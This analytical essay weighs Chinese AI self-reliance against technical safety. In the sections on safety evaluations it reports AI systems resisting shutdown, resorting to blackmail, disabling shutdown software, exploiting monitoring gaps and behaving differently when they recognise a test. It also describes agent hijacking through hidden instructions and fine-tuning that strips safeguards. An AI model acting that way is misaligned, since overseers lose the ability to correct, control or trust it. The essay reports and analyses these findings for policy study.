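Trade data show why China has to choose which imports to replace. An economist at the Peking University School of Economics and several co-authors examined about 5,000 categories of goods. They called an input a key import if China could not yet supply it, or if foreign producers had a clear advantage in cost, scale or quality. Between 2012 and 2016, 2,811 categories of Chinese exports needed at least one key import, down from 3,129 between 2002 and 2006. The figures are old, but no country could remove thousands of such dependencies. Many would not be worth removing, since the definition covers soybeans and iron ore as well as lithography machines.

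Advocates of self-reliance can answer that a missed chokepoint does far more harm than a false alarm. ZTE had bought American chips without trouble for years before the United States banned the sales in 2018. Friendly suppliers can also become unreliable. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government began to restrict exports of some of ASML's less advanced lithography machines. Han Yanni (2025), of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges in Beijing, writes in *关键核心技术攻关的案例研究与启示* ("Case Study and Enlightenment of Key and Core Technology Research") that states increasingly use technological superiority as a sanction and an "invisible weapon".

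This is a good argument for insuring against some unlikely cut-offs, but it does not help officials rank 305 chokepoints in one industry, and they cannot prioritize them all. Han also recommends choosing targets by technological maturity, market demand and product type.

### Lin Xueping and the ballpoint pen

In a book on supply chains quoted by The Asymmetric, Lin Xueping, a manufacturing expert who advises a think tank under China's industry ministry, compares the products on chokepoint lists to the tip of an iceberg. Each product depends on several intersecting supply chains, so nobody can find all the weaknesses by studying one industry. Lin also distinguishes products that China "can't make" from products that it makes but that "can't be used". He considers the first a real technical stranglehold, while the second often has causes outside the technology.

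His best-known example of the second is the ballpoint pen. China made 38 billion of them a year, more than any other country, but imported the steel for the tips. It already made and exported the tungsten carbide balls, China Daily reported, although English accounts often say it could not make them. The missing part was the ball's socket, which pen makers cut from special steel wire 2.3 millimetres thick.

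In 2011 the science ministry launched a national project on materials for pens. The state-owned company Taiyuan Iron and Steel (TISCO) spent five years developing the steel, with 60 million yuan of state money, and produced its first wire in September 2016. According to TISCO, a pen maker put the steel through about a thousand tests, and a pen with the new tip wrote continuously for 800 metres. The company's shares rose nearly 30 per cent. A metallurgist quoted by Caixin Global in January 2017 thought pen makers might not need imports after another year or two.

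In 2021 China reportedly still imported 80 per cent of its ballpoints, according to The Asymmetric's *Why China still can't make ballpoint pens*. The new material did not work well with the Swiss machines that shape the tips, or with Japanese and German ink. Steel mills also had little reason to set up a production line for such a small market.

The prices help to explain why pen makers did not switch. China imported slightly more than 1,000 tonnes of the steel a year at about 120,000 yuan a tonne:

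1,000 tonnes × 120,000 yuan = 120 million yuan a year

120 million yuan ÷ 38 billion pens ≈ 0.003 yuan per pen

The state grant was therefore only half of one year's import bill. But even free steel would have saved a pen maker less than a third of a Chinese cent per pen, and a tip that leaked or skipped would have ruined the whole pen. The 80 per cent figure is less reliable than this arithmetic, because it is second-hand and it is unclear whether "ballpoints" means balls, sockets or complete tips.

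If Japan stopped selling the steel, a Chinese company would know how to make it, so a defender of the project could say that it succeeded as insurance. Pen makers would still have to adjust their machines and ink, however. Nobody had threatened to stop selling the steel, so Huo and colleagues would presumably not call this a stranglehold.

Lin sees the same pattern in advanced machine tools. Foreign companies still supplied 91 per cent of China's in 2021, after a national programme that began in 2009. The beds of these machines need a special cast iron, and Chinese toolmakers buy too little of it to justify a foundry developing it. Reliability is another obstacle. In a 2024 essay, *如何突破中国制造的瓶颈* ("How to Break Through the Bottlenecks of Chinese Manufacturing"), Lin recalls that former military factories built televisions from military-grade and industrial-grade parts. These broke down more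 often than Japanese televisions made from ordinary commercial parts, because Japanese engineers had designed the parts to work well together.

The pen analogy fits AI frameworks better than AI chips. Huawei's MindSpore works, but most developers have no reason to leave PyTorch while it remains available. Unlike pen makers, Chinese buyers of the most advanced AI chips cannot get the foreign product they would prefer, because of export controls. The market for AI chips is also large enough to pay for the software and support that the pen steel never had.

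### Outside pressure and duplicated effort

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, argues that foreign pressure may force progress in China's AI industry but does not do so automatically. This view is more cautious than a popular argument for self-reliance, that foreign restrictions make China stronger by forcing it to innovate. Cai was answering a question about whether more pressure would strengthen the industry, in Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just alarmed Washington, and there were reports that the US government might restrict Chinese models.

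Cai expects higher costs at first, then a push towards substitution, and possibly a leap in capability, but only after a long time. The leap would depend on China improving its frontier technology, basic research, industrial applications and international ecosystem together. If China responds only with "duplicative construction or low-grade substitution", Cai warns, outside pressure may make the technology gap permanent. Cai does not explain how this would happen. One possibility is that companies have less reason to improve mediocre products when their customers cannot buy abroad, and that duplicate projects occupy engineers who might have built something better.

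Chinese officials have worried about duplication too. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and by May Chinese developers had produced 79 large models. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* quotes Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, urging local governments to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction. Yang Miaoxin and colleagues see the same danger worldwide, and expect overcapacity and incompatible standards if every country builds an independent computing system.

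Supporters of self-reliance would instead address duplication through more central direction. Zhang Yunquan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained that the "battle of a hundred models" had scattered scarce compute and delayed a foundation model of national standing. Zhang wanted the state to assemble teams as it once did for nuclear weapons, missiles and China's first satellite.

Central direction could prevent 30 cities from building the same thing, but it would not necessarily prevent low-grade substitution, since the pen-steel project was a national programme. It might also eliminate the wrong competitors. In July 2023 the government chose six companies, including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, to lead work on national standards for large models. It did not choose DeepSeek, which a hedge fund had just founded.

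### DeepSeek as a way around the restrictions

Liu Youjin and Li Wei call American policy a "long-board fence" (长板围栏). The term comes from the image of a barrel that can hold only as much water as its shortest board allows. In their account, the United States has used its greatest strengths, such as chip design, to fence China in. China could try to match those strengths, but Liu and Li think DeepSeek found a cheaper option, which was to replace some of the missing compute with better algorithms.

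DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models save compute by using only a few of their many specialised parts, called experts, for each piece of text. About 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active at a time, or 5.5 per cent. DeepSeek also compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed so far, which can fill much of a chip's fast memory in a long conversation. Liu and Li put the saving at 93.3 per cent, so data that once took 15 gigabytes would take 1. This is particularly useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

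Liu and Li also compare prices. In early 2025 OpenAI charged the equivalent of 438 yuan per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from its o1 model, and DeepSeek charged 16 yuan for R1, about 27 times less. The gap reflects the market more than efficiency, because a price includes whatever profit the seller can get. But it explains why so many small companies tried R1.

Open release made DeepSeek hard to exclude. Amazon made DeepSeek's R1 model available on 30 January 2025, and by 5 February Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had also offered DeepSeek's models or tools for running them. American companies were earning money from a Chinese model, and their customers would have complained if Washington had banned it. Liu and Li add that the model kept spreading through shared code after some authorities blocked DeepSeek's own service.

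The conclusion that better algorithms broke the hardware restrictions goes too far, because DeepSeek still needed Nvidia chips for training. Its methods are also public, so an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can adopt them and still have ten times as much effective compute. Efficiency and openness therefore help China keep good AI running under restrictions, but they do much less to stop China falling behind, which some consider the real danger.

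Cai is more optimistic about the longer term. If Washington restricts Chinese models further, Cai expects competition to shift from catching up with closed American models to a contest over open models used worldwide. How fast a technology spreads would then matter as well as its best performance. Cai still suggests "tiered openness", with different rules for different technologies, to protect China's most valuable results.

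### Openness by permission

Advocates of self-reliance can reply, with good reason, that open technology stays open only while others permit it. American companies own many of the platforms where developers share their work. In 2019 GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, restricted the accounts of users in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Even Liu and Li, who are enthusiastic about open source, write that American restrictions on companies such as Zhipu extend to PyTorch as well as CUDA.

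MERICS found that Chinese technologists and policymakers have long feared export controls on open-source software. This is partly why the government increased its support for the Chinese site Gitee and for Baidu's and Huawei's frameworks. MERICS thought such controls unlikely, but noted that members of Congress wanted to keep Chinese organisations out of projects on the open RISC-V chip instructions. Cai concedes that Washington could shut out Chinese models without announcing a ban. It could put their developers on the Entity List, stop American companies from hosting the models, or issue security warnings that make customers nervous.

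The reply is right about everything that requires continuing cooperation, such as hosting, joint development and access to the next version, but wrong about already published technology that Chinese engineers could maintain alone.

The two camps want much the same thing. Liu and Li recommend a national open-source alliance, Chinese open-source licences and more research on core technology. The camps still disagree about timing. Developers who move to a Chinese framework now give up help from foreign contributors while it is still available, but developers who wait may lack the skills to carry on if that help is cut off. For software, a sensible and cheap compromise is for China to keep copies of the important projects, pay some engineers to learn how they work, and go on using the international versions. No such compromise exists for lithography machines, because they can't be copied the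 way software can.

### Control without ownership

Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin give the selective view a theoretical basis with the idea of "open strategic autonomy" (开放性战略自主). They first distinguish "AI sovereignty", which concerns whether a state has the legal right to govern AI on its territory, from "sovereign AI", which concerns what the state is able to do in practice. They are more interested in capability, while Zhao Jingwu's proposed right of technological autonomy belongs mainly to the legal discussion.

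Zhang and Chen base their argument for openness on how developers build AI. Companies in many countries have to rent foreign computers and send their data abroad. Those that work in languages other than English may need foreign text to train on. Many users access models on servers in other countries, and investors and researchers move across borders. A state that cut all these links would have less AI to control. Zhang and Chen conclude that technological sovereignty now means having "control" (控制权) rather than "ownership" (所有权) within a system of mutual dependence, and that governments should develop the ability to produce and use AI and give up the hope of possessing every ingredient.

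Zhang and Chen recognize the risks of relying on foreign suppliers. They note that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted sovereign AI at a 2024 summit in Dubai, and that the idea served Nvidia's interest in selling chips. A country could follow Huang's advice, train a model in its own language on its own data, and still depend on Nvidia for every replacement part. They also warn developing countries that Western governments could use supply chains as weapons.

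Zhang and Chen do not say exactly what control without ownership consists of, but China's own standard of "independent and controllable" technology suggests an answer. That standard includes the ability to make, inspect, change and keep running a technology, and only the first of these requires China to manufacture it. A hospital would meet much of the standard if it ran a foreign open-weight model on its own computers, had engineers who could adapt it and kept spare chips.

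The self-reliance camp can reply that control without ownership works only if the owner has competitors. A buyer with five possible suppliers can ignore a threat from one of them. But ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, and Lin points out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for 80 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. These three countries have coordinated their restrictions, so buying from all of them would not protect China. This objection is correct, and it shows that self-reliance is most worthwhile where suppliers are few, allied with one another and willing to refuse sales.

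### Mutual leverage and rare earths

China can also protect itself by making others depend on it. In the 2024 interview that contains the equipment figure, *全球供应链深刻重构，中国如何打好攻防战？*, Lin contrasts a government's "control power" over advanced technology with the "connecting power" of ties between companies. The American government has a great deal of control power, but Lin argues that it often cannot use all of it because so many American companies buy from and sell to China that a complete cut-off would damage the American economy.

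The clearest case is rare earths, 17 metals used in, among other things, strong magnets for hard drives, electric motors and chipmaking machines. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Cai describes China's position in rare earths and other minerals as a potential constraint on American AI. Doerfler (2025), in *Supply Chain News Roundup*, covers a Brookings Institution discussion of American dependence on both adversaries and allies for critical inputs, including inputs for defence products.

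Beijing used this leverage in 2025. In April, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, and some foreign car factories soon had to pause production. In late May, Washington imposed a brief ban on exports of chip-design software to China. Under a truce, China then agreed to approve more rare-earth exports, and the United States lifted several restrictions, including the software ban. Chinese chip designers regained access to the software within weeks, much sooner than any Chinese company could have written replacements.

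Advocates of self-reliance can point out that the truce did not bring China any extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. China used its leverage to recover something Washington had only just taken away, but not what Washington most wanted to withhold. Leverage also diminishes with use. Liu and Li note that the United States is building a rare-earth supply chain with Australia and Canada. Each Chinese restriction gives the Americans more reason to hurry, just as American chip controls gave China more reason to make chips. And leverage requires China to be better than others at something, so it is partly a product of self-reliance. Xi took this view in April 2020, when he called for China to increase other countries' dependence on its supply chains to deter them from cutting China off.

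Leverage is also hard to reconcile with openness. Cai wants countries such as France and Japan to see China as another option that makes them less dependent on any single supplier, and says they should not exchange dependence on the United States for dependence on China. But governments whose car factories have stopped because of a shortage of Chinese minerals will be wary of relying on China for anything else. They may accept its open-weight models, which Beijing cannot take back, but still refuse its chips and cloud services.

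## The case that owning the technology does not make AI safe

Some Chinese authors in AI research, law and emergency planning care more about how an AI system behaves than about who made it. Most of them do not argue directly with the self-reliance camp, but their work implies that replacing a foreign supplier with a Chinese one does not remove the danger if it lies in what a model has learned or in what people do with it. A system built entirely in China could still deceive its users, fail in an emergency or help a criminal.

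### Authors who start from behaviour

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. In an interview with a People's Daily commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that such a system would be so capable that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could end in catastrophe. Developers now align models mainly by training them to give answers that people rate highly, a method Zeng expects to fail with superintelligence. Zeng considers privacy leaks and disinformation more manageable because they can be addressed through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation.

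A Chinese laboratory would face the same mismatch of goals even if it used Chinese chips, and a plentiful supply of chips might make the problem arrive sooner. Zeng thinks it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety, which is hard to reconcile with the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity. However, Zeng does not discuss foreign dependence and speaks warmly of China's official AI initiatives, so the interview is not an attack on self-reliance. Parts of it are speculative. Zeng expects superintelligence to become conscious and hopes that it could develop its own empathy, which nobody knows how to bring about, but the argument about mismatched goals does not depend on either assumption.

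Weng (2025), in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, warns of an AI "Chernobyl". Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, thinks that officials usually consider how a danger develops and what damage it does, but pay too little attention to what caused it and to its effects on later generations. Weng proposes three baselines for the design of AI systems:

- **Transparency.** Independent auditors should be able to trace how a system reached a decision, and users should see its reasons. Developers should also keep a record of data from collection to deletion.
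- **Prevention.** Designers should treat the worst case as certain to happen. Critical systems need a physical cut-off that works independently of the algorithm, like a circuit breaker, and a city's management system needs a simple offline version that can keep water and power running.
- **Blocking.** Governments should stop today's AI from passing on harm to later generations, such as high energy use, misuse of stored biometric data and the loss of human skills.

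Most of these measures would work on a system from any country. Weng writes that auditors could check an algorithm by standard methods without the developer publishing its source code. A circuit breaker would work no matter who designed the chip. Chinese ownership would help with another of Weng's proposals, lifelong liability for developers, because Chinese courts can hold a Chinese company liable more easily than a foreign one. Chinese ownership would do little to help freeze similar systems worldwide after a dangerous failure, because that would need foreign cooperation.

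The Chernobyl comparison is also evidence that owning a technology does not guarantee its safety, though Weng does not use it that way. Soviet engineers designed the reactor, and Soviet staff were running it when it exploded in 1986. The authorities knew of a weakness in the design but had not properly explained it to the operators, and national control of the technology made this secrecy easier.

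The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") in January 2026. The report describes large models as black boxes whose developers cannot easily trace an error to its cause. In CAICT's tests, language models gave false or unfaithful answers more than 10 per cent of the time, and models that also handle images did so more than 30 per cent of the time. CAICT recommends red teaming, checks against reliable sources, and tests that disguise whether a model is being evaluated.

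The most alarming cases in the report involve American models. OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials by the research group Palisade, despite explicit instructions to allow it. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs in which it faced being shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic had the weights, code and training data of their own models, and that did not prevent the behaviour, even if a reader might take these cases as reasons to avoid American products. CAICT also cites research in which reasoning models behaved more safely when they recognised a test. The largest of these models had 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek's R1.

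A frontier safety policy is a developer's promise to take specified precautions if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators make these policies compulsory. China's emergency law divides disaster response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. A safety policy would fit the first two, since a developer would choose its precautions in advance and then test its models regularly. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

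These policies would treat Chinese and American models alike because the precautions depend on what a model can do. When the policies are voluntary, however, a company can drop them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The paper cites this as a reason to put such requirements into law.

### What a foreign supplier can withhold

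Supporters of self-reliance can argue that control over AI is necessary for safety but does not guarantee it. On this view, somebody has to inspect a system, repair it and shut it down if necessary, and Chinese users can do none of this if a foreign supplier controls it. The system would then behave well only as long as the supplier's goodwill lasted. Because this argument does not claim that Chinese AI behaves well, an unsafe Chinese model does not refute it.

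Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, drew the underlying distinction between safety and controllability in a June 2017 Huanqiu article opposing a special edition of Windows 10 for the Chinese government. He wrote that these are the two indicators of network security. A product that works properly meets the standard for safety, but it fails on controllability if its maker can manipulate or monitor it. He compared systems that rely on foreign core technology to buildings on sand. Ni had long promoted a Linux-based Chinese operating system, which stood to lose from Microsoft's offer.

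More recent support comes from CAICT, which reports that companies building services on someone else's model often do not know its data, framework or parameters. They can add a knowledge base or a filter afterwards, but cannot deal with risks inside the model.

But CAICT's complaint also applies to Chinese suppliers. A Shanghai clinic that licenses a closed model from a Beijing company cannot see inside it either. The supplier's nationality matters mainly because a Chinese regulator can order a Beijing company to cooperate. The argument therefore combines access to the system with legal power over its supplier. Whether a safety task needs either one depends on the task and the layer of technology.

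### Which safety tasks need which layers

**Chips.** Engineers can test a model's behaviour without knowing how its chip works, but they need the manufacturer's help to look for tampering in the hardware, which is why Chinese regulators asked Nvidia for documents about the H20. Moving a model to Chinese chips is a reason to repeat its safety tests, even if it remains as capable as before, because the move can involve quantization. Huawei's engineers quantized R1 for Ascend by converting it to INT8, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes quantization among the changes that can defeat a model's safeguards.

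Engineers who can read a framework's code can find and fix ordinary flaws without waiting for a supplier, even if they do not own the code. PyTorch's code is open to everyone, and in 2003 Microsoft agreed to let Chinese government reviewers read the code of Windows. But Wu Jiangxing (2022) argues in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* that neither theory nor engineering can completely eliminate vulnerabilities and backdoors, which applies to Chinese software as much as to foreign software. The code also reveals little about how a large model will behave, which depends mostly on the weights.

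There is a logical limit as well. *A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory* (2026), a paper in a Chinese computing journal, sorts safety questions into three levels:

1. Engineers can settle a *decidable* question in advance, and so can prove that a system is safe in that respect.
2. With a *semi-decidable* question, they can discover that a system is unsafe but may never be able to confirm that it is safe.
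3. At the hardest level, they cannot even be sure of discovering that it is unsafe.

No general method can determine, for every program, whether its code will ever send a forbidden command. Someone who runs a program for long enough will eventually see such a command if there is one, but no amount of waiting can prove that it will never come. Owning the code does not change a question's level of difficulty. The paper places current AI risks below the hardest level, but urges engineers to rely less on proof in advance and more on measures that work while a system is running, such as isolation, limited permissions, human approval and a kill switch.

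Access to a model's weights makes a large difference to testing. An evaluator who can only send questions learns only about the bad answers those questions produce, which Tse and colleagues call a lower bound on the worst a model could do. For a closer estimate, testers must modify the model as an attacker would, for example by training it further on harmful requests. If a model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests but answered all 1,000 after an hour of further training, its refusals would offer little protection once anyone could download the weights.

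An evaluator needs the weights for this work but does not have to own the model. Chinese researchers can download Llama, and American researchers can download DeepSeek's models. Holding the weights also lets a user correct some faults without the developer, but it lets others undo the correction. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has made leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model fail. This is a problem for Weng, who wants developers to build algorithms with an ethics check at their core that nobody can bypass.

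The self-reliance argument is more persuasive for training data. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the data, and a model that never learned something cannot be made to recall it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. Only someone who controls the original training can use it, and companies that publish weights usually keep the data private. A Chinese user therefore cannot filter the data of a finished model, whether foreign or Chinese, but Chinese regulators could require a Chinese developer to filter the data for its next one. Even then, a model with internet access may find the missing information online.

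Whoever operates the computers that run an AI system can limit its permissions, keep records and turn it off. A hospital can do all three with a foreign open-weight model on its own servers. If the model runs on a company's servers in California, the hospital can disconnect, but it cannot stop the model from serving anyone else or look through the company's logs for misuse.

Chinese developers also lose much of this control when they release a model openly. Z.AI, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, wrote the open-weight framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. They acknowledge that a developer cannot recall downloaded weights or see how people use them, and that a correction works only for users who install it. Z.AI reduced this risk with its GLM-5.3 model by letting selected security partners test it first, then widening access, and publishing the full weights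 only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI has a commercial interest in showing that open release can be responsible, though much of the framework describes how it can go wrong.

Governments can also limit a system they do not control by giving orders to its users. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent by an Austrian developer, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The concern about mistaken deletions would have been just as valid if a Chinese company had made OpenClaw.

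### Four imaginary systems

Suppose four hospitals in a Chinese city each use AI to look for tumours in scans. Chinese companies made the chips, software and model for two of the systems, and could maintain them without foreign help. The other two depend on a foreign supplier that could withdraw its service. In each pair, one system passes a demanding set of behavioural tests and the other fails because it misses too many tumours.

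Imagine also that a system that passes harms 10 patients a year through its mistakes, and one that fails harms 60. The foreign supplier has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in any year, and the disruption would harm another 200 patients. Each foreign-dependent system therefore has an additional expected harm of 0.05 × 200 = 10 patients a year. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the definition of security:

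| Definition | Home-made, passes | Home-made, fails | Foreign-dependent, passes | Foreign-dependent, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour only | Joint best | Joint worst | Joint best | Joint worst |
| Independent and controllable only | Joint best | Joint best | Joint worst | Joint worst |
| Ni's two indicators, with both required | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
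| Holistic national security concept | Best | In between | In between | Worst |
| Expected number of patients harmed a year | 10 | 60 | 20 | 70 |

Everyone can agree on the best system, but not on whether a hospital that cannot have it should choose the home-made system that fails or the foreign-dependent one that passes. The standard of independent and controllable technology favours the home-made system, although that system misses more tumours. Ni's indicators reject both, so they are little help to a hospital that has to buy one of them. The holistic concept counts both weaknesses as security problems but provides no way to weigh one against the other.

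Estimating the harm shows which system is better, but the answer depends on the circumstances. With these numbers, the foreign-dependent system that passes is the better choice unless the yearly chance of a withdrawal exceeds 25 per cent, since 10 + 0.25 × 200 = 60. If doctors could read the scans themselves and reduce the harm from a withdrawal to 40 patients, that system would be better even if a withdrawal were certain. For a power grid, the Chinese system may be the better choice. If a withdrawal would harm 2,000 people and the other figures stayed the same, the two systems would be equal at a yearly chance of only 2.5 per cent, so a rule of always choosing Chinese technology would suit the grid better than the hospital.

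A system can pass a test and still be unsafe, because either supplier could have hidden a harmful behaviour that the test did not trigger. A hospital with reason to distrust the foreign supplier should raise its estimate of the risk from that supplier, but it should not assume that a Chinese supplier poses no risk.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

In published tests, the safest models do not all come from one country. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 leading models on 94 kinds of risk. Most of the researchers belong to the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi leads. They found the American Claude models safest overall, with the Chinese DeepSeek models and the American GPT models alongside or close behind. Google's Gemini models and Meta's Llama models were less consistent under attack. Nearly all the models did well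 on familiar problems such as hateful content, but much worse when they acted autonomously or gave scientific help that could be dangerous. The institute studies such dangers and so has an interest in drawing attention to them, but it has no obvious reason to rate Claude highly, since Anthropic does not offer it in China.

The study includes two DeepSeek models with the same architecture, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek optimised Speciale for long reasoning, and it was less safe than V3.2 on several measures. Tong and colleagues see a trade-off between reasoning and safety, though one pair of models is limited evidence for that. The comparison does show that a company can make its own product less safe through its training choices.

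American government evaluators have been more critical of Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American ones. In such an attack, an AI agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, such as an email, instead of its user's instructions. CAISI says it is part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI, so it has an interest in finding American models better. But it also reports results that favour a Chinese company. In its full assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026, CAISI found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but was potentially more robust against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

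CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also examined Kimi K3, the Moonshot AI model that had alarmed Washington. CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks during the evaluation. Both institutes work for governments that see foreign cyberattacks as a threat, which may explain their choice of test. The result should also concern Beijing, since criminals could use a Chinese model against Chinese companies.

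Chinese evaluators have found similar problems. Zhang and colleagues report that CAICT tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025 and rated two as high-risk. One concern was how easily people without expertise could use the models to produce complete attack code. CAICT promotes its own safety benchmark and works closely with the companies it evaluates, so it has reasons both to find problems and to avoid embarrassing its partners. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, and AI agents that get worse as they expand their own memory and tools. The lab also develops models, so it has a stake in how the industry measures safety.

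In October 2026 a Chinese AI safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But during long tasks it could still disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group has some interest in publicising failures, though it also reported the improvement. The finding supports Weng's call for a physical cut-off, because even an owner with full authority over a model cannot rely on a software switch that the model can disable.

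These results show that Chinese ownership does not prevent unsafe behaviour. Whether self-reliance makes a model more or less safe remains untested here, because DeepSeek's developers depended on Nvidia chips for much of the models' training. A better test would compare Meituan's domestically trained LongCat-2.0 with a similar model trained on foreign chips.

Much of the safety evidence is also missing. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 per cent, and for nine by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI industry and has no direct stake in Chinese safety policy. But its count probably exaggerates the problem, because it gives a minor variant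 the same weight as a major new model. The companies may also have run tests without publishing them.

Chinese regulators probably know more than the public does. Since 2023 they have required many public AI services to undergo a security assessment before launch. They could not easily impose this on a foreign developer that stays out of China. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems, with less attention to catastrophic risks. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety policies, and none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Five of the 17 other signatories had not either.

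### Where control matters

Access to a system and Chinese ownership of it contribute differently to each safety task:

| Safety task | Access to the system, or control over it | Chinese ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Test ordinary behaviour | Helpful; permission to send questions is enough | Irrelevant while the supplier allows testing |
| Estimate the worst a model could do | Access to weights is necessary but not sufficient | Irrelevant if the weights are public; otherwise helpful |
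| Look for tampering in a chip | Access to the design is helpful but not sufficient | Helpful, though domestic chips need checks too |
| Keep dangerous knowledge out of a model | Control of training data is necessary but not sufficient | Helpful, because regulators can give orders to the developer |
| Correct a fault inside a model | Control of the weights is necessary but not sufficient | Helpful if the developer must make the correction |
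| Shut down one local copy | Control of its power supply is sufficient | Irrelevant |
| Recall published weights | No available form of control is sufficient | Almost irrelevant |
| Trace misuse of a hosted model | Access to the operator's records is necessary but not sufficient | Helpful to Chinese investigators |
| Keep a service running after a supply cut-off | Local copies and spare parts are helpful | Helpful; necessary only if other suppliers and manual methods cannot fill the gap |

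Chinese buyers could obtain by contract much of the access they need to inspect and repair AI systems. A hospital, for example, could refuse any system it cannot run on its own servers, and ask for the weights and the right to an independent audit. Some foreign suppliers would decline, and American law would forbid others to agree. In those cases a Chinese product could be the safer choice if it comes with the access the foreign supplier did not provide. The hospital could not inspect or repair a closed Chinese model either, and would depend on a regulator to act on its behalf.

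## Does self-reliance draw attention and money away from technical safety?

Money, skilled people and leaders' time are limited, so a country that devotes a great deal of them to self-reliance might neglect technical safety, which is work on how AI systems behave. For example, moving a model to a Chinese chip could reduce safety without changing the model's behaviour, if the engineers who got it running would otherwise have tested the model.

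The pursuit of self-reliance displaces technical safety work only if that work shrinks, or grows more slowly than it otherwise would, as a result. A large gap between the two budgets does not establish this, because the money spent on self-reliance might not otherwise have gone to safety.

Good evidence of displacement would show safety work faltering soon after a push for self-reliance. Researchers would also need to identify what the two were competing for, such as a grant budget that officials cut or engineers whom a company reassigned. The best test would compare similar companies that ran the same number of safety tests per model before some moved to Chinese chips and others stayed with Nvidia. If the companies that moved then ran fewer tests per model than the others, the move would be a likely cause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the case for displacement rests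 on less direct evidence.

### Attention in policy texts and newspapers

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measures which terms appear near "safety" or *anquan* in official EU, US and Chinese AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The texts include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Guo and Zhang moved a window of 15 words or set phrases through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

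NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 1 means that the terms always appear together, and 0 means that they do so no more often than chance. The closest terms were:

| Rank | EU: "safety" | US: "safety" | China: *anquan* |
|---|---|---|---|
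| 1 | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |
| 2 | Security (0.32) | Reliability (0.34) | Evaluation or testing (0.23) |
| 3 | Trustworthy AI (0.27) | Risk mitigation (0.23) | Rights and interests (0.23) |

Of the 135 Chinese windows containing "stability", 128 (95 per cent) also contained *anquan*. The published counts imply about 6,200 windows in total, of which 2,294 (37 per cent) contained *anquan*. The two terms therefore appeared together about 2.6 times as often as expected by chance, which gives the score of 0.24.

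None of the 20 terms closest to *anquan* explicitly means self-reliance. The nearest candidate is "chain" (链条), which might refer to supply chains. The list also includes "evaluation", "grading" and "filing" (the registration of a service with regulators). This is some evidence that self-reliance has not taken over the official language of AI safety.

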